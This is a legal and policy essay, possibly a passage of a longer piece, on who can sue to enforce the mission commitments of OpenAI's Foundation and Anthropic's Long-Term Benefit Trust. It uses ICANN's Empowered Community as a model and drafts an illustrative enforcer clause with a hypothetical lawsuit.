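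Part of the objection still applies. In a later letter about OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025, Not for Private Gain pointed out that the for-profit company's operating agreement had made the mission its directors' primary duty, and that a public benefit corporation's directors would have no such duty unless its certificate created one. The final terms partly addressed this. Not for Private Gain's November update reported that the Group's certificate now contains the mission and that its directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. On other matters, such as what to charge for a model or whom to sell it to, they may weigh the mission against investors' returns. If they weigh these badly, an attorney general can act against them only through the Foundation or the California memorandum.

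It is unclear whether a stockholder suing over the safety and security promise would need to meet the 2 percent threshold. Section 367 covers suits to enforce the duty to balance, and the promise forbids balancing, so a small investor could argue that the threshold does not apply. A person with no shares could not use that argument, because section 365(b) also rules out duties to beneficiaries that might arise from the certificate's public benefit terms.

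### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders discussed enforcement more openly. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation with the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In 2023 it published *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that the rights to "elect, remove, and sue directors belong exclusively to the stockholders". Customers and suppliers can at least bargain with a company, but the general public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for harm. Anthropic wrote that becoming a public benefit corporation would let directors consider the public's interests but would not make them answerable to the public.

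Anthropic addressed the enforcement problem by changing who controls the company. It created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The stock lets the trust elect and remove a growing number of directors. By the time of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to offer shares to the public, these directors were to make up a majority of the board. Anthropic called the result "a different kind of stockholder". It had listed electing, removing and suing directors as stockholders' three exclusive rights, and it gave the trust the first two.

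The Trust would probably need other stockholders to join it in bringing a section 367 suit over how the company balances competing interests. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the Trust holds a single Class T share, and that the registration statement gives Class T stock no economic rights. That share is far less than 2 percent of Anthropic's stock, and it is hard to see how it could have a market value of $2 million. The trustees have little need to sue while they can replace most of the board, but the right to sue would matter if they ever lost that power.

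If the trustees themselves neglected the mission, someone would need standing to sue them, and Anthropic's lawyers planned for that. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the arrangement they helped to draft as a "purpose trust", which exists to achieve a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. Under the old rule in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, such a trust failed unless it was charitable, because nobody could enforce it. A Delaware statute makes these trusts valid and lets their creators choose who will enforce them.

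According to Morley and colleagues, the Trust's enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have owned a "sufficient percentage" of it for long enough. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the lawyers' description and adds, "I don't know what this means." Without the required percentage and length of time, it is difficult to know how many investors qualify. Anthropic was free to choose who could hold the trustees to a purpose that includes the benefit of humanity, and it chose itself and its larger investors. Of all the documents, only the Trust's has a stated plan for private enforcement.

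The plan protects investors much better than it protects the public. The trustees elect most of the board that would decide whether the company sues them, so the company is unlikely to sue unless its board has fallen out with the trustees. The other possible plaintiffs are the stockholders, who would seldom complain that trustees were too relaxed about safety. They might well complain that trustees were too strict. The Trust's purpose requires trustees to make sure that Anthropic combines "its pursuit of profit" with its mission, so an investor could accuse them of neglecting profit.

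No published term lets a member of the public enforce the Trust. An attorney general would also have trouble enforcing it, because the power to enforce charitable purposes covers only charities. A purpose that includes investors' returns is broader than charity, as "benevolence" was in *Morice*. Attorneys general could still sue Anthropic under general laws, as Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but Anthropic has no charity's assets for them to protect and no nonprofit board for them to supervise. OpenAI's structure therefore gives officials more scope to enforce a promise to humanity than Anthropic's does.

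Stockholders also have a say in whether the Trust survives. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and stockholders could agree to amendments, as could the trustees and directors until the Trust could elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority was to grow as the Trust gained power. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's but identified the investors' ability to end the Trust's role as the key difference. At OpenAI, the memorandum at least gives California's attorney general notice and time to object before the nonprofit gives up control.

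The current terms are hard to check. In the certificate Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found no way for stockholders to override the Trust, and concluded that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. With the public offering, Anthropic's seven founders were also to receive, through a company of their own, a share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters other than the Class T directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the people the Trust is supposed to check can overrule it without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

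The lawyers may have had good reasons. Morley and colleagues called the Trust a "modest experiment", and few investors would put billions of dollars into a company if strangers could sue over whether it was good for humanity. The public benefit form is also useful without lawsuits. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). When Musk made a very high offer for Twitter in 2022, its directors could not have refused it simply because they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down a buyer like that. But the public can't force them to use that freedom, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

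A member of the public would have to buy shares to test any of this in court. Anthropic has applied to list its stock on Nasdaq, and after a listing, a shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue over how its directors balance profit and mission. Enforcing the Trust would require holding a minimum percentage of the company for a minimum period. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, so even one percent would cost billions of dollars.

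## Can a charter serve all of humanity and still name someone who can sue?

Anthropic could choose who enforces its Trust partly because the Trust is not a charity. But charities can choose enforcers too, even when they serve an enormous public. ICANN, which coordinates the Internet's domain names, is a California public benefit corporation, the kind of charity that section 5142 covers. *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) requires it to act "for the benefit of the Internet community as a whole", a class of billions of people whom nobody could list.

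Yet a body other than ICANN's board can take ICANN to court. When the US government was about to end its formal ties with ICANN, a working group looked for someone else who could hold the board to its promises. The plan in CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) created an association called the Empowered Community. Its five members are groups within ICANN that deal with Internet addresses, country domains such as .uk, general domains such as .com, individual users and governments. The association appoints nearly all of ICANN's directors and can remove them. It must also approve any sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets, and it can enforce these rights in "any court with jurisdiction over ICANN".

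OpenAI lacks a private enforcer mainly because its charter doesn't name one. The purpose is so broad that an ordinary person can't sue without a clause allowing it, but drafters can still write that clause. Breadth remains a problem once a case begins, because a judge may have to decide what benefits humanity. ICANN's bylaws reduce that problem by giving the Empowered Community specific powers, such as removing a director, that a court can enforce without deciding what is good for the Internet.

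At least one of OpenAI's law firms knew about such arrangements. Two months before OpenAI incorporated, *Current Corporate Status of ICANN under California Law* (2015), by Adler & Colvin and Sidley Austin, advised the working group on outside bodies' rights to choose directors. That does not show that anyone proposed a similar clause to OpenAI's founders.

### Voting members outside the board

A charter could make twenty universities and research institutes the charity's members, let them elect a third of its directors, and bar their staff from its board. In California, section 5142 would then let any of the twenty sue in the charity's name over a breach of its purpose, without showing a special interest.

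The members would need real votes. According to BTW Media, ICANN publicly considered a worldwide membership in 1998, but by 2000 its bylaws distinguished "Members" who took part in its work from members in the legal sense. OpenAI would also have to delete the statement in its certificate that it has no members.

ICANN's working group later proposed making the community its sole legal member, then dropped the idea. Commenters objected that California law gives members some powers that nobody can waive, including the power to dissolve the corporation. The committee for individual Internet users withdrew its support in October 2015, as Domain Mondo's *ALAC Withdraws Support for CCWG's Proposed ICANN Membership Model* (2015) reported. The group made the Empowered Community a "designator" instead, which can appoint and remove directors but lacks a member's other statutory powers. This avoided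 the risk of dissolution, but section 5142 lists members but not designators, so a designator needs some other basis for suing over the charity's purpose.

Membership could fail in less obvious ways. If the board can amend the charter alone, it can abolish membership before the members sue. The members may also never want to sue if the board chooses new members or if the universities depend on OpenAI for grants and computing power.

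### A named body with a contract

A charter could instead state that one named organization may sue to enforce the charity's purpose. Because an outsider is not ordinarily a party to a charity's charter, the charity and the organization would also sign an agreement containing the same provision.

The best authority for naming someone who can sue is a comment in the newer Restatement, quoted in *Embracing the Tension* (Dale, 2016), a paper on donors' rights. The terms of a charitable trust may "confer upon others power to enforce the trust", and whoever holds that power has a special interest and therefore standing. The holder need not belong to a small class. Dale thinks a donor can also get standing by contracting for it with an incorporated charity.

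Some state statutes let the settlor of a charitable trust designate people to enforce it. Delaware Code's *Effect of provisions of instrument* (2025) allows the settlor to designate even people not yet born. Iowa Code's *Settlor — enforcement of charitable trust — designation* (2024) lets the settlor choose enforcers by name or description, to act if the settlor has died or is not competent. Delaware's statute is hard to reconcile with the "exclusive" power that Marvel gave the attorney general in *Wier*. It also refers to trusts and settlors, while OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation. No court seems to have decided whether a corporation can use the statute to name enforcers in its charter.

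In California the organization would rely on the contractual-interest route. However, the California Legislature required an interest "in the assets", and a bare right to sue may not qualify. ICANN's Empowered Community would have particular trouble meeting this requirement because the bylaws forbid it to hold any interest in property. Wyle and Nelson wrote in *A Charitable Catch-22* (2006) that California donors cannot sue unless they reserve "specific rights of reversion or control". A careful drafter would therefore give the enforcer some control over an asset, such as a right to have it transferred to another charity after a serious breach.

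A donor can name an enforcer in a gift agreement, but that enforcer could protect only that gift. An enforcer who can protect everything the charity owns has to be named in the charity's own charter.

An enforcer with the right to sue may not know when to use it without access to the relevant documents. For example, one of the five groups in ICANN's Empowered Community asked for documents about a proposed acquisition involving .org, the domain many nonprofits use. ICANN refused because the group's inspection right covered only financial records and board minutes, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*.

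The other weakness is that a party who wins may be unable to enforce the ruling. Namecheap, which sells domain names, won a ruling against ICANN from an independent review panel, and a court confirmed it in February 2025. Two months later Namecheap (2025) asked the court to enforce the ruling, complaining that ICANN considered itself "judgment-proof" because its bylaws protected it from any order to act. This is only Namecheap's account, but a drafter could prevent the argument by stating in the charter that a court may order the charity to comply.

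### A specific duty to a defined group

A charity can keep a purpose that covers everyone and also promise something specific to a few parties. OpenAI's charter could, for example, require the Foundation to ensure that five named institutes receive the safety test results for every major model thirty days before its release. An institute that did not receive the results could sue for them.

This resembles the Iowa case in which a nonprofit could challenge the loss of money it had been promised. The institute would probably sue for breach of contract or claim a special interest in its own reports. Section 5142's provision for contractual interests fits less well, because a right to information is not obviously an interest in the charity's assets.

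The charter would have to name the institutes. Church Law & Tax's *Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* (2009) describes an Alabama case, *Rhone v. Adams*, in which a church and a school could not enforce a trust because they would benefit only if the trustee picked them. A duty to inform "such institutes as the board considers suitable" would risk the same result. That wording would also let the board drop an institute that asked awkward questions.

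This device probably has the best chance of the four in federal court. In *FEC v. Akins*, voters had standing because they lacked information the law entitled them to. OpenAI would answer that the voters' right came from a statute, not a charity's promise, and a court might agree.

The right would be easy to enforce but narrow. An institute could demand a missing report, but could not stop the Foundation from selling control of the business. The reports might still be useful to people with wider rights, including the attorney general. The board could also undermine the duty by running fewer tests, unless the charter specified the required tests.

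### An agreement with the state

The California memorandum binds only OpenAI and the attorney general. A different agreement could name several institutes and let any of them enforce its main terms if the attorney general did not act within sixty days of a written request.

The institutes would sue as intended beneficiaries of the contract. Residents of East Los Angeles lost a similar claim in *Martinez*, but an express term would give the institutes much of what those residents lacked. If the term gave an institute rights over an asset, such as the shares that let the Foundation appoint the Group's directors, the institute might also qualify under section 5142. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement like this with a charity.

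The charity's board could not amend the agreement alone, but it could with the attorney general's help. A later attorney general might want to remove the institutes' rights, so the agreement would also have to require the institutes' consent to any amendment. An attorney general may not want to offer such a term, because it gives up some control over enforcement. Officials might also choose institutes that are unlikely to embarrass them.

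None of the four devices can guarantee a hearing in federal court, because the charity and the enforcer cannot create an Article III injury by agreeing that one exists. A clause should therefore send disputes to state court.

### A clause for OpenAI

The clause below is an illustration that OpenAI has not adopted. It would add a named enforcer without changing the Foundation's purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

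> 1. The Foundation must not give up its power to appoint the Group's directors unless the Enforcer consents or a court finds that doing so would advance the mission.
> 2. The Foundation must give the Enforcer 90 days' notice of any plan to give up this power, along with the board's papers on the plan.
> 3. The Enforcer may sue in California's state courts to enforce this clause, and the court may order the Foundation to comply. After a deliberate breach of paragraph 1, the Enforcer may require the Foundation to transfer its Class N shares to [a named charity with the same mission].
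> 4. The Foundation must pay the Enforcer's reasonable legal costs, up to $3 million a year, unless a court finds its suit frivolous.
> 5. The Enforcer is [a named charity]. It may not hold a financial interest in any AI developer or assign its rights under this clause. If it cannot serve, a court must appoint a replacement.
> 6. Amending this clause requires the Enforcer's consent. The clause expires after 20 years.

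Suppose the Foundation's directors agree to sell the Class N shares to a group of investors for $40 billion and plan to complete the sale in 30 days. They notify the attorneys general and send the Enforcer a two-page letter but none of the board's papers.

On day 3 the Enforcer objects, asks for the papers, and sends the investors a copy of the clause so they cannot later claim they bought without notice of it. On day 10 it sues in San Francisco, notifies California's attorney general, and asks the judge to stop the sale until the case is over.

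The Foundation argues that section 5142 does not cover a Delaware corporation, that *Wier* leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and that the Enforcer has no interest in any asset. Gonzalez Rogers rejected the Delaware argument in Musk's case, though her ruling does not bind a state judge. To show an interest in an asset, the Enforcer can cite its right to have the Class N shares transferred. If the judge decides section 5142 does not apply, the Enforcer can sue for breach of its contract. The Enforcer would probably be allowed to continue, but no court has ruled on a clause like this one.

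The judge then needs no knowledge of AI to see that the Foundation has withheld the papers and intends to sell too early. She orders it to wait. The Foundation hands over the papers and asks her to find that the sale would advance the mission.

The judge now has to consider what benefits humanity. The directors say $40 billion would pay for a great deal of medical and safety research. The Enforcer replies, as *Not for Private Gain* did, that no price could make up for the loss of control. Neither side can prove much about the next twenty years, but paragraph 1 puts the burden of proof on the directors, so if the judge is not persuaded either way, she forbids the sale. The Enforcer recovers only its legal costs.

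Even if the directors had secretly completed the sale after the Enforcer's letter, the judge could cancel it, provided section 5142's other conditions were met. She might be reluctant to transfer the shares to another charity, so paragraph 3 reserves that remedy for a deliberate breach. Dale advises donors to keep restrictions moderate because courts are more likely to uphold moderate ones.

The clause does not let the Enforcer challenge a model's release, a salary or a grant. Those decisions could do more harm than a sale, but a right to contest all of them would make the Enforcer something like a second board.

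### The case against naming an enforcer

Private enforcement costs money that a charity could spend on its work. The $3 million a year in the illustration would hardly affect the OpenAI Foundation, but a similar clause could ruin a small charity. Guaranteed legal fees might also encourage the Enforcer to sue over disputes that a letter could settle. Without guaranteed fees, though, the Enforcer might be unable to afford a case against OpenAI, and the clause would then have little effect.

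A more serious worry is that somebody will use the enforcer for their own ends. A rival could donate to it, place friends on its board, or feed it complaints just before a share sale. ICANN's working group had similar concerns and excluded inspection requests made for commercial or political reasons or to harass. Tate (2010), in *Should Charitable Trust Enforcement Rights Be Assignable?*, asks whether someone given the right to enforce a charity should be able to transfer it, and notes the danger of frivolous lawsuits. The illustration forbids assignment because a right to sue OpenAI could be worth a lot to a competitor.

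Gillen (2016), in *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement*, favors letting the creators of charitable trusts name enforcers, with controls on suits that are vexatious or would not serve the trust. He points out that members of a very large class of beneficiaries have little incentive to enforce a trust, since each is unlikely to gain much. On that view, giving everyone the right to sue OpenAI might produce few serious lawsuits, and a named enforcer with money and staff would be more useful.

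An enforcer can also prevent a charity from changing when it should. Dale gives the example of a polio charity that wants to stop funding a machine for polio patients once a vaccine arrives. AI is changing much faster than medicine did then, and control of one company may matter far less in 2040 than it does now. The expiry date and the option of asking a court reduce this problem, but a delay of several months could still be harmful.

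The hardest objection is that humanity did not choose the Enforcer, and a few experts in San Francisco may be wrong about what is good for a farmer in Bangladesh. ICANN tried to address this by including users and governments from around the world in the Empowered Community, which can challenge its decisions. Governments cannot vote when the Community challenges a decision based on their own agreed advice. But the Community's group for general domains includes the companies that run and sell them, so part of the industry ICANN oversees helps decide when to challenge it.

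An OpenAI enforcer could have a similarly broad board, but it would then act more slowly and still could not claim to represent everyone. It could more credibly claim the narrower job of making the directors justify to a judge their decision to give up control. The attorney general could still oppose the enforcer in court, or sue when it did not, and a charity's founder cannot remove that public oversight. In an 1867 case that Dale quotes, a Massachusetts court refused to enforce a donor's instruction that his trustees answer to nobody.
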